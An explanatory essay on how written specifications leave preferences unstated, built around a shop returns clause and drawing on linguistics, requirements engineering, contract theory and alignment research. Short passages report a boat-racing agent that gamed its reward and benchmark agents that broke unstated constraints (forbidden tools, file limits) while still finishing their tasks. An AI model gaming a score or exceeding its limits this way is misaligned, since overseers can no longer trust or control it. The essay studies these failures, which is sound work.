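# Turning written specifications into decision policies, and the preferences they leave unstated

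## What does it mean to get a decision policy from a written text?

People tell machines what to do in ordinary language. A company gives its returns policy to a customer-service program, engineers write requirements for a medical device, and a chatbot's developer publishes a description of its intended behavior. Each of these texts is a specification, meaning it sets out how a system should behave. A system cannot act on a specification as it stands, because it has to do something in every case that reaches it, including cases the author never thought about.

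Take a shop with this returns clause:

> Refund customers who return goods promptly and in good condition. Be generous with loyal customers.

The clause alone doesn't determine how to handle any of these three returns. The first is an unopened kettle, returned twenty days after the sale. The second is a toaster whose box has been opened by a buyer who has shopped there for ten years. The third is a cracked lamp, and nobody can tell whether the customer or the courier cracked it.

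The shop's software needs a decision policy, which is a mapping from each situation it may meet to an action, or to probabilities over actions. If S is the set of situations and A the set of actions, the policy is a function π: S → A. For the shop, a situation includes the days since the sale, the state of the goods, the customer's history and any known facts about the damage. The actions might be a full refund, a partial refund, a voucher, a refusal, or a question to the customer. The policy covers every situation, so a program that has no rule for day 20 and does nothing has in effect refused the refund. Many policies fit the clause (one with a cutoff at 14 days, another at 30), and getting a policy from the text means ending up with one of them.

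Which policy the owner would want depends on the owner's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Here, a preference means a ranking of outcomes or actions, including how much of one good a person would give up for another. For example, the owner may be willing to lose forty pounds on a doubtful claim to keep a ten-year customer, but unwilling to lose four hundred. A hidden preference is relevant to the choice but not stated in the text, and the author either holds it or would endorse it on considering the case.

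The words "or would endorse" matter because a text can be silent for several reasons, and readers can't tell from the text alone which one applies. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) distinguish these reasons in *Position*, which argues for keeping formal languages alongside natural ones. The owner may know what should happen to the lamp and expect any sensible reader to know it too. The owner may have no view until a cracked lamp arrives, and then have a strong one. Or the owner may be leaving the matter to the assistant's judgment, which still rules out some choices. A wrong guess is a failure in all three cases, which Wagner and colleagues separate from real indifference, where any outcome will do (the colour of the refund slip, for example).

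### Four defects that go by one name

The refund clause can have at least four different problems that need different fixes, though writers on the subject often use "ambiguity" for anything unclear.

Strictly, a text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings that call for different actions in some case. For example, to "return" goods can mean to send them back or to get them back to the shop. If a customer posts an undamaged lamp and it arrives cracked, the customer has returned it in good condition on the first reading but not on the second. Real policies can be ambiguous too. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that handle returns, uses clauses drawn from Amazon's policy. It points out that one clause lists several conditions, including unused goods, attached tags and original packaging, but leaves open whether a customer who misses one of them loses the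 whole refund or only part of it.

A term is vague when it has borderline cases. Two days is prompt, three hundred is not, and twenty could go either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that speakers can clear up an ambiguity by declaring which sense they meant, but they cannot settle a borderline case that way. If the owner now announces that "promptly" means within 30 days, the owner is making a new rule, not reporting what the word meant all along. The same entry quotes Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1902 attributed vagueness to the speaker's unsettled habits of language. On his account, it can be uncertain whether the speaker would have included a case, even if they had thought of it. So asking the owner about day 20 may create a preference that did not exist before.

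A text is underspecified when nothing in it settles a choice the system must make. Suppose the owner confirms that "return" means "send back". The clause still has no rule for who bears the loss when nobody knows when the lamp was damaged, though none of its words are unclear on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of someone who plans to visit "one of my sisters", which has a plain meaning but doesn't specify which sister. Its other example, which is closer to the shop's problem, is a person who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked. Raw meat would annoy that person in a restaurant but would be right at a butcher's.

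Two provisions conflict when they call for incompatible actions. Suppose an opened box does not count as good condition, so the ten-year customer does not qualify under the first sentence of the clause, but the second sentence seems to support a refund. These sentences conflict only if the first lists the *only* customers who get refunds. If it just guarantees refunds to some customers, the shop can refund others too. Resolving a real conflict requires deciding which provision takes priority, which again depends on what trade-offs the owner would accept.

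The literature does not distinguish these consistently. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) counts vague wording as a source of ambiguity. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) uses "vagueness" for a requirement that omits necessary details, which this report calls underspecification. *LHAW* (2026) does separate requests with several valid readings from requests with missing information. Two papers that both report on "ambiguity" may have measured different things, so it is worth checking how each changed its texts.

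The most exact version of the distinction comes from telecommunications. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied the standards for 5G networks, which describe in English how equipment should handle each message. For each combination of equipment state and incoming message, they counted the next states that the standard allows. Having exactly one is fine, having none is a "gap", and having two or more is a "fork". Fixing a gap requires writing the missing rule, while a fork can be fixed by tightening the existing text or having the machines negotiate the choice openly. They excluded cases where every permitted reading leads to the same visible result.

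A search of 36 procedures produced 197 candidate defects, of which domain experts accepted 185. Sixty of the 197 made two independently built 5G systems behave differently. In one case, a legal command to release a data session carried an out-of-date session number. One system released a single session, and the other cut the device's whole connection.

### Why a missing preference is harder to find

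A careful reader, using a dictionary if needed, can find both senses of "return" in the text. But rereading the clause will not reveal the owner's view on courier damage, because no word in it refers to that. Dang and colleagues make the same point about their gaps, which have no keyword to search for and become apparent only when someone imagines the particular state and message that expose them. Similarly, according to *HiddenLens* (2026), reviewers miss such gaps in software requirements because the requirements look complete and well written.

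There is some measurement of how much worse absence is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave 48 computer tasks to language-model agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. Each task came in a complete version and in versions where the goal, the background information or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran inside four "harnesses" (the software that feeds a model its context and executes its tool calls), for 20,160 runs in all. The results for constraints, such as which files an agent may open, are the striking ones:

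| Constraints in the text | Runs that obeyed them | Runs that finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fully stated | 98.7% | 77.0% |
| Ambiguous | 46.6% | 72.3% |
| Missing | 4.7% | 77.5% |

The right-hand column is the worrying one because agents finished the work about as often without the constraint as with it, so someone who checked only the finished product would notice nothing wrong. The designers deliberately put forbidden tools within reach and scored each run against a rule that the request had left out. The 4.7% therefore shows how rarely an agent guesses a rule when there is a temptation to break it, not how often an ordinary omission does harm.

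An agent in doubt could ask. Asking is a form of elicitation, which means finding out someone's preferences by giving them questions, cases or choices. Huang and colleagues found that with three of the four harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only about a tenth of the runs with defective instructions.

### From preference to behaviour

Between what the owner wants and what the software does there are four steps:

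preferences → text → reading → machine-usable object → behaviour

Information goes missing at the first step, when the owner writes two sentences and leaves the rest out, for reasons that deserve separate treatment. Wagner and colleagues put a limit on what anyone can recover afterwards. Let Y be the output the author has in mind, T the task (the set of all outputs the author would accept), U the text and Ŷ what the machine produces. If each depends only on the one before it, then

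I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the initial uncertainty about what the author has in mind, and the mutual information I(Y; U) is how much reading the text reduces that uncertainty. The inequality means that no later step can recover what the text left out.

The limit applies only to information about this particular owner, not about shop owners in general. If nearly every shop refunds goods that break in the post, a system that knows this will usually do what this owner wants without having learned anything about the owner. The limit also holds only while the text is the sole source of information about the owner. The shop's past refunds, or the owner's answer to a single question, would provide more.

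At the second step, the reader picks an interpretation and brings in background knowledge. The rejected interpretations usually leave no trace. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an airline policy with a list of conditions that may apply to cancelling a booking, or only to the refund that follows. In one trial, OpenAI's GPT-5 refused to cancel. In another trial of the same task, it treated the conditions as applying to cancellation for a refund. Either reading is defensible, but a passenger who was refused would not have known about the other one.

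The third step turns the reading into something a machine can use, and here information gets *added*. There are three main kinds of object.

One form of decision policy is a set of executable rules. Formalization translates a text into logic or code that a computer can execute or check. Whoever writes a line such as `days_since_sale <= 14` supplies a number that the clause does not contain. Wagner and colleagues compare this with translating an English sentence about a nurse into a language with grammatical gender, where the translator has to choose a gender or add words to avoid choosing. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that the translator may silently commit to one plausible reading. It proposes translating the same requirement several times and flagging it when the resulting formulas disagree. This should catch different readings of "return",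 but it will miss any gap that every translation fills with the same guess.

Another is a reward function, which gives outcomes or actions a numerical score. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives scores, and adjusts itself to score higher over time. To build one for the shop, someone has to decide how many points a kept customer is worth compared with a pound lost, which the clause doesn't specify.

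The last is a trained language model, a program that learns to predict what comes next from a very large body of text and is then trained further to follow instructions. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds to a given input. Some developers train models on a model specification, a document stating how the developer's language model should behave; Anthropic calls its own a constitution. They may also use a judge model, a second language model that decides whether a response complies with a rule or a specification. The judge also has to interpret the text, so its interpretation of "promptly" affects how the trained model behaves, as does everything else in the training data. Nobody can identify a particular weight that stores the cutoff for "promptly".

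Even then, the system has to apply the policy. Someone or something must decide whether to count the days from the sale or from delivery, count them, and inspect the lamp. If any of these facts are wrong, a good policy gives a bad answer.

### Parsers, decision trees and language models

Earlier systems kept these steps separate, which makes them good places to see what happens at each one. Ghosh, Elenius and colleagues (2014), in *ARSENAL*, built a system at the research institute SRI International that turned English requirements into logic. A parser first worked out the grammar of the sentence. Rules that experts had written by hand then converted grammatical relations into logical ones, and a last stage produced a formula. One requirement concerned an incubator for infants: if the status of the lower temperature setting is invalid, the regulator must raise a failure flag. The output,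 slightly abbreviated, was

`G(Status = Invalid => Interface_Failure = TRUE)`

where `G` means "at every moment". The English sentence has no "at every moment" in it. ARSENAL added the operator to every requirement by default, unless it met a word such as "initialize".

ARSENAL reached an F-measure of 0.63 on 188 sentences that its builders had not used for tuning. This score combines how much of the output was correct with how much of the correct answer the output included, and a perfect score is 1. In one of the more serious errors, ARSENAL dropped the negation from "A Radio Infill Unit shall never initiate a communication session" because its rules treated "never" as an expression of time.

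The formal model was useful in another way. In a case study on a network protocol, Ghosh and colleagues asked one of the documentation's original authors for a property that the system ought to have. The author answered that a machine in a certain waiting state should eventually leave it. An automatic checker then found that the machine could stay there forever if a particular start-up message kept arriving, because the timer would keep resetting. The engineers had assumed this would not happen, but the documentation did not state that assumption. Formalization can therefore expose a missing assumption, though here it did so only after an author supplied a new property to check.

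In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) turned text into complete policies for a simulated taxi and a simulated car on a highway. The policies were decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions with an action at the end of each branch. Online workers filled in a tree from a fixed list of conditions and actions, then described it in their own words. A neural network trained to reconstruct the tree from its description did so exactly in 87% of taxi cases and 81% of highway cases. The resulting trees served as starting policies for reinforcement learning. The best of the 15 to 25 language-derived trees tested began with a higher reward than a random tree and reached a higher maximum.

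Those accuracy figures are for an easy version of the problem. The workers wrote the policy *before* the text, so the network had a right answer to recover, and the fixed list limited what anyone could have meant. The refund clause was not written from a finished tree. Once the learner starts improving its score, it can also depart from the worker's tree wherever another choice scores higher under a reward the worker did not write.

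In a follow-up, *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2023), Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues tried to infer what a person wanted. Players of the board game Risk described their strategies in prose, rated six goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, on a scale from −100 to 100, and chose up to eight constraints. A model trained on about a thousand examples inferred the goals and constraints better than the average human interpreter did. These ratings are much closer to preferences than a tree is, since they record how strongly a player wants something and leave the choice of moves to an optimiser. However, the researchers chose the six goals, so players could not rate anything else they cared about.

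Current language models don't need a separate formula or tree, because they can read the specification and act on it directly. Systems that still translate text into executable rules now mostly use language models to do so. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of sellers and buyers, the prompt for the customer-service agent simply contains the returns policy as plain text. The agent may approve or deny a refund, and must not mention any period or condition that the policy does not explicitly contain.

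With the refund clause in that prompt, the agent would have to decide about the unopened kettle on day 20, so the model must in effect apply a cutoff, even though the agent is instructed not to name one to the customer. No line of code states the shop's actual policy, so an owner who wanted to know it would have to test the model on kettles of many ages, and more than once for each age, given that GPT-5 gave opposing answers about a single airline clause.

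## Why do written requirements leave preferences out?

The shop owner could have written a longer clause. There are at least six explanations for why people don't, and they differ on which preferences end up missing. This affects the remedy, because asking the author fills some gaps but not others.

### Leaving the obvious to the reader

Ordinary conversation already works by leaving things out. The philosopher H. P. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that speakers follow a Cooperative Principle, which means that they contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Grice divided this into maxims under four headings:

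- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't state what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Hearers use these maxims to infer things that nobody has stated, which Grice called implicatures. In one example, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver can infer that it may well be open and have petrol to sell. Both people must have the relevant background knowledge and assume that the other has it too.

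The refund clause leaves out a great deal that any cooperative reader would assume, such as that the customer bought the goods at this shop. A reader will also infer that late returns normally get nothing, because if the shop refunded everybody, there would be no reason to mention promptness. This inference is weak support for reading the first sentence as a list of the *only* customers who get refunds, since a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The owner could add "we look at other cases individually" and the clause would still make sense.

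On Grice's account, then, the missing preferences should mostly be commonplace ones that a reader from the same background can easily recover. Problems arise when the writer misjudges the reader. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues make the same point about software projects in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*: leaving things unsaid saves tedious explanation if people share an understanding of what was left out, and causes confusion if they don't. Grice also noted that a speaker may be unable to foresee what else a hearer will want to know. In conversation the hearer can ask, but someone may read a returns policy months after it was written, when the owner isn't there to answer questions.

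Grice's theory is better at explaining why writers normally leave things out than at identifying what a particular writer meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among its problems that it predicts too many implicatures, that its maxims can clash, and that speakers may have goals other than cooperation. For example, a clause printed on a till receipt has to be both brief and informative, and the maxims don't specify how much information to leave out for brevity.

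### What experts don't mention

Requirements engineers, who find out and record what a piece of software should do, explain these omissions through tacit knowledge, which people often use all the time but do not, or cannot, put into words. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) describes two forms of it: experts omit what they consider common sense, and they cannot consciously reflect on some of what they know about their work. This leads to what Emebo, Varde and Daramola (2021), in *Common Sense Knowledge, Ontology and Text Mining for Implicit Requirements*, call implicit requirements, which are needs that people assume a system will meet although nobody mentioned them during requirements gathering.

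Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, observed this at DNV, a company whose surveyors inspect ships and certify them to sail. DNV was replacing the software that about 1,000 surveyors use. Its developers had carefully sought surveyors' input, holding a three-day workshop with 50 of them and testing features with the same group every two or three months. The researchers then interviewed nine developers, managers and surveyors, and spent more than 80 hours following surveyors around ships.

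Observation showed parts of the work that surveyors had never mentioned because they thought them irrelevant to software. One surveyor estimated that talking to people on board took up half of the working day. A captain who likes the surveyor will open hatches and stop maintenance work. These conversations often take place around a checklist or a drawing of the ship, on paper or on the surveyor's screen, but the developers did not know that their software played a part in them.

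Other knowledge was hard to explain. A surveyor who had been aboard for only minutes decided to check all the lights certified for explosive environments, then found many other faults. When asked what prompted the check, the surveyor could cite only experience, bits of information picked up on boarding, and a "gut feeling".

The surveyors also had requirements they hadn't noticed. In interviews they described their work as more orderly than it was. On deck they worked in short, unpredictable gaps while crews measured gas or moved cargo, and entering a fault into the application took so many taps that they photographed it or wrote it down by hand instead. Nobody had asked for the feature to be "usable in a two-minute break", although that preference determined whether surveyors used it.

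Here the written requirements omit the knowledge that the expert relies on most and the outsider lacks. This is nearly the reverse of Grice's case, since a developer could not have learned about the captain's coffee by reading cooperatively. How to recover the knowledge depends on why the expert left it out. *Unknown knowns: tacit knowledge in requirements engineering* (2011) distinguishes people who don't realise their knowledge is valuable, people who can't articulate it, and people who don't know they have it. It also mentions people who withhold it for their own advantage. A direct question may be enough if the expert merely underrated the information, but it didn't help much with the surveyor who had the gut feeling.

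It is unclear how often tacit knowledge is the reason requirements are incomplete. In *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), a survey of 228 organisations in ten countries, respondents chose their five most critical problems from a list of 21. "Incomplete and / or hidden requirements" received the most votes, 109 (48%), and 43 respondents considered it a major cause of project failure. But that option includes requirements that people concealed, forgot or never thought of, so the figure can't show how much of the problem is tacit knowledge. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), based on interviews at 12 companies, identified tacit knowledge as a difficulty and noted that none of the earlier studies it compared itself with had done so. The problem may be rarer than requirements engineers suppose, or teams who never discover what they missed may blame the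 failure on something else.

Software can help with only part of this. Emebo and colleagues built a tool that searches requirements for signs of hidden needs, and most of these signs are visible in the wording, such as ambiguous sentences, vague phrases and hedges like "normally". The tool might well flag "promptly", but not the missing rule about courier damage.

### What isn't worth writing down

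Even an owner who could put every preference into words might sensibly leave some out. Leaving nothing out would require what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies the reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews decades of work by economists and lawyers on why nobody writes one. One of its examples is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

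People can't imagine every contingency, and investigating and drafting terms for the ones they can imagine takes effort. Longer contracts also give courts more to get wrong. Suppose a contingency has probability p, handling it badly costs L, and a term covering it costs c to devise, write and apply. The term is worth having only if

p × L > c

If the shop handles 5,000 returns a year, one in a thousand involves a dispute about courier damage, and a bad decision costs £40, then the missing rule costs at most £200 a year. An afternoon with a lawyer could cost more. If cost explains the omissions, texts should leave out rare and cheap cases first, and leaving them out is reasonable.

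It also predicts that drafters will tend to leave out matters that are frequent and important but hard to verify, such as whether a customer is lying about when the toaster broke, because nobody could enforce the term. Omitting something hard to measure can also be a reason to omit something easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argue that paying teachers for test scores, which a school can measure, draws effort away from teaching creative problem-solving, which it can't, so a flat salary may work better. An owner who cares about both speed and courtesy might likewise set no target for speed, for fear of getting quick, rude service. Someone reading the policy could then wrongly conclude that the owner didn't mind slow refunds.

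Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to circle around hitting targets without ever finishing the race, which its designers had not anticipated. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for gaps instead of treating each one as a mistake.

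Contracts can work despite always being incomplete because norms outside the contract fill the gaps. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot will knock it over, because the reward doesn't penalize doing so. A human worker on the equivalent contract, paid per box, will walk around the vase. Lawyers would say that the worker's contract has an implied term against breaking things, which comes from custom and from what a court would decide. Because both parties know these norms in advance, they can safely sign a short contract. The norms also protect the worker, since no reasonable court would expect the worker to move the boxes if the employer had locked the door.

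Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same outside resources. They don't think a designer could solve the problem by loading one community's norms into the machine, because it would have to work out which norms apply in each setting. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase may be fine, unless the vase is sacred to those patients. The human worker knows the norm and also has reasons to follow it, including the prospect of lost wages, a bad reputation and guilt. A machine could learn the norm without having any equivalent of those reasons.

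### What the drafters would rather not settle

Drafters sometimes deliberately leave out a term that would be practical to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several motives that economists have studied. The parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or they may prefer to have a judge with better information fill the gap if a dispute arises. One party may keep quiet to protect an advantage. For example, a supplier who knows that its lamps often crack in the post has little reason to propose a clause about breakage, because doing so would alert the buyer to the problem. The parties may also use strategic ambiguity, leaving one point open because specifying it would encourage one of them to exploit another point that they can't specify.

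In 1955 the US Supreme Court ordered the desegregation of public schools "with all deliberate speed". Like "promptly", the phrase set no date. The justices were unanimous, which a fixed deadline might have made difficult. Lower courts had to settle the timetable, and many school districts used the vague wording to delay for years.

This explanation predicts that the missing preferences will be the contentious ones, or those that depend on facts nobody has yet. These may be frequent and expensive cases, which the cost explanation predicts the drafters would have covered. The shop might have two owners, one who would refund an opened toaster and one who wouldn't, who agreed on the words "good condition" because each could accept them. There is then no single preference behind the phrase for a reader to find. A program that applies it consistently to every toaster settles the disagreement in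 one owner's favor, possibly without either of them noticing.

### The genie and the short wish

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no short wish carries everything its maker values. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you want her out. The pump can't take instructions in English, so you set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre.

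Suppose you ask a device to get your mother out of a burning building and forbid it to use explosions. She could still fall from a window and break her neck. Each further patch covers only a path that someone has thought of. Yudkowsky argues that the original request sounded safe only because neither the person making it nor a human rescuer would consider plans they found appalling. Adding "alive" to the request is not enough, because you also care about burns and trauma, and you would weigh these against other things. You would certainly trade the family dog's life for your mother's, but perhaps not a stranger's. Nobody can tell in advance which of these values will matter, because that depends on how the device gets her out.

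The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest message that fully describes it. Yudkowsky holds that the Kolmogorov complexity of all the judgments you would make is finite but large, and concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The obvious reply is that this measure assumes a reader who knows nothing. Let V stand for the author's values and R for what the reader already knows. K(V), the length of a description of V from scratch, may be large while K(V | R), the length of what must be added to R, is small. "Get my mother out" is a sufficient instruction for a firefighter. Yudkowsky accepts this much and allows for a genie that shares all your standards of judgment, to which you could say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", or nothing at all. The disagreement is about whether a machine can be that kind of reader.

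In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made considerable progress on the problem of specifying human values. It could judge whether an outcome was good or bad nearly as well as an average person, and it generally did what users meant rather than what they literally typed. Barnett inferred that specifying human values was easier than Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had claimed, since one could simply query a model. Barnett did not claim that anyone had solved the separate problem of getting a system to *care* about the answers.

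In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about how much complexity has to go into what a superintelligent machine wants, and had never been about whether the machine could predict or understand human values. For somebody writing a refund policy, it matters that both accounts separate knowing from wanting, as the case of the worker and the vase did, and it matters little who believed what in 2007. *Alignment Is Proven Tractable*, another reply to the older pessimism, makes the suitably modest claim that people can now convey values to a machine to some extent, which makes the problem tractable but doesn't solve it.

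*Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026) gives the most developed version of the short-text reply. It argues that a language model trained on a vast quantity of human writing already has a detailed picture of human morality, so the specification can be a short pointer to that picture. The post notes that even a short instruction to be as harmless and ethical as possible did surprisingly well in Anthropic's early research. Yet it puts Anthropic's current constitution at about 22,000 words, which seems long if a short pointer is enough.

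The post's explanation is that longer texts add nuance. It also gives another reason, without quite drawing the connection. The model has learned many cultural versions of morality and many contradictory ideas, so a pointer has to select among them. Where the text contradicts itself, the model has some freedom to choose.

The short-text reply seems right about the burning building, where almost everyone wants the same thing. It is much weaker for the shop. General knowledge of morality doesn't determine whether this owner would accept a kettle on day 20, and a model can't have learned the surveyors' routines from the written record if no surveyor wrote them down. In terms of the formula, K(V | R) is small where the author's values are ordinary and grows as they become more particular, so the text needs to be longest where the author differs from other people.

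### Preferences that don't exist yet

Both sides of that argument assume that V already exists and that the only difficulty is communicating it. Two other lines of work cast doubt on this.

In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most everyday terms have "open texture". We define a word with certain situations in mind and can't rule out every possible doubt about how it applies. Waismann asked what we should say about a creature that seemed to be an ordinary cat but then grew to a gigantic size. Even careful use of the word "cat" doesn't settle this, because the question has never arisen. More precise rules can reduce vagueness, but Waismann thought that no definition could remove open texture, which he described as something like the *possibility* of vagueness.

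H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considered a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The rule clearly covers a motor car, but it may not settle whether a toy car with an electric motor is allowed. Hart gave two reasons for this. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and because they can't, their aim is itself partly undetermined. They wanted peace and quiet in the park, but had never weighed it against the pleasure of children with toy cars. When a toy car arrives, somebody has to weigh the two, and doing so makes the original aim more definite.

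The legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected to Hart in 1958 that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether a ban on vehicles in the park would cover a working military truck that local patriots want to mount there as a war memorial. If anything, the example makes the drafter's job harder, since it suggests that the word "vehicle" doesn't settle even the case of a truck.

The shop would have this problem if a customer bought a downloadable audiobook and "returned" it by deleting the file. The owner wrote the clause with kettles in mind, and there is no established way to apply "return" or "good condition" to a deleted file. Unlike the cost explanation, open texture predicts gaps that a bigger drafting budget would not have closed. These gaps should appear where the world has changed since the author wrote.

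The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the trouble isn't confined to novel cases. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they gave people pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win, and the other a lower chance of a large one. For instance:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
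|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. Somebody who prefers the safer bet ought to ask at least as much for it as for the riskier one. But 127 of the 173 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

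The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the result was an artefact of the experiments, caused for instance by weak incentives. In 1979 they reported that it persisted despite their controls, which included real payments. Slovic later argued more generally that people often construct a preference when a question calls for one, instead of recalling one they already have.

The evidence doesn't show that all preferences are like this. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately used closely matched bets, where one would expect the form of the question to matter most. Rewording the question is unlikely to make the shop owner want to refund a smashed lamp after 300 days. The doubtful cases are the closely balanced ones, which include many of the cases that a policy leaves open.

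If people construct their preferences in those cases, some hidden preferences don't exist yet, so nobody can extract them. Wagner and colleagues' inequality relies on the author having an output in mind, and here the author has none. The definition of a hidden preference as something the author "would endorse on considering the case" also becomes ambiguous, because the author might endorse different things depending on how somebody presents the case.

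In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), a language model questioned people about their preferences, and users reported that this brought up considerations they had not anticipated. The questions may have uncovered existing preferences or helped to form new ones. We can't tell which from the study, because it tested the model's predictions against judgments that the same people gave right after the questioning.

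An owner could check for this by answering two questions about the opened toaster. The first is whether to refund £40 or risk losing a ten-year customer. The second is how much the owner would pay, at most, to keep that customer. If the owner refuses the refund but then names £60, the answers conflict, and the owner has to decide between them because reading the clause more closely won't reveal what the owner really wanted.

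## What does a system do about a preference nobody wrote down?

The shop's software still has to handle the next return, whatever the reason a preference was left out of the text. A program that maximises a written score will use up anything the score leaves out, and this provably ends badly under fairly broad conditions. A language model does whatever its training makes likely. That is often what the author wanted, but it's hard to predict when.

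### Optimisers use up what the text omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who tells a robot only part of what they want. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The model assumes the following:

- The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A possible state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one thing means less of another.
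- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The written objective mentions only J of the L attributes, with J < L, and rises with each of those.
- The robot keeps improving the written objective until it reaches the maximum, or forever if there is no maximum. It knows nothing else about the person's wishes.

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the objective doesn't mention is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on something the objective does mention, so the state would not be final. This happens even though the objective only omits these attributes and doesn't penalize them.

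An attribute's floor may be harmless, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when the loss is severe. The theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any incomplete objective and any u, however low, the robot eventually drives utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, this guarantee of harm breaks down for some incomplete objective.

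The proof uses the same swap. Because the set of states with utility of at least u is compact, one of these states has the highest written score. From there, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little further and raise a mentioned one. The new state scores higher than every state in the set, so a robot that continues towards the maximum has to leave the set.

Suppose the shop's returns desk has ten staff hours a day. It spends x hours processing refunds quickly and y hours treating customers with care. The owner's true utility is ln x + ln y, with x + y = 10, but the written target includes only x.

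| Hours on speed (x) | Hours on care (y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The written score rises with every row of the table. At (5, 5), a little more time is worth the same on either task. At (9.9, 0.1), moving the next minute to speed loses the owner about a hundred times as much utility as it gains, but the optimiser still moves it. Utility falls without limit as y approaches zero.

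If we measure the attributes as a = ln x and b = ln y, the example meets the theorem's condition exactly. Utility is then a + b, and the limit on hours is eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 10. Neither a nor b can exceed ln 10, so in any state with utility of at least u, neither can be below u − ln 10. The set of these states is therefore bounded, and it is also closed.

Optimizing only some preferences usually goes wrong because of diminishing returns, which logarithms conveniently model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers specify only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes these two, total utility rises at first and then falls below where it started. The same happens with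 any other pair of the four attributes.

### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes that the robot optimises fully. If the desk starts at (1, 9), shifting hours to speed helps the owner until x reaches 5, then starts to undo the gain, which is gone when x reaches 9. A weak optimiser that stops before x reaches 9 therefore still leaves the owner better off than at the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this pattern. Under mild conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation of a stand-in score intensifies.

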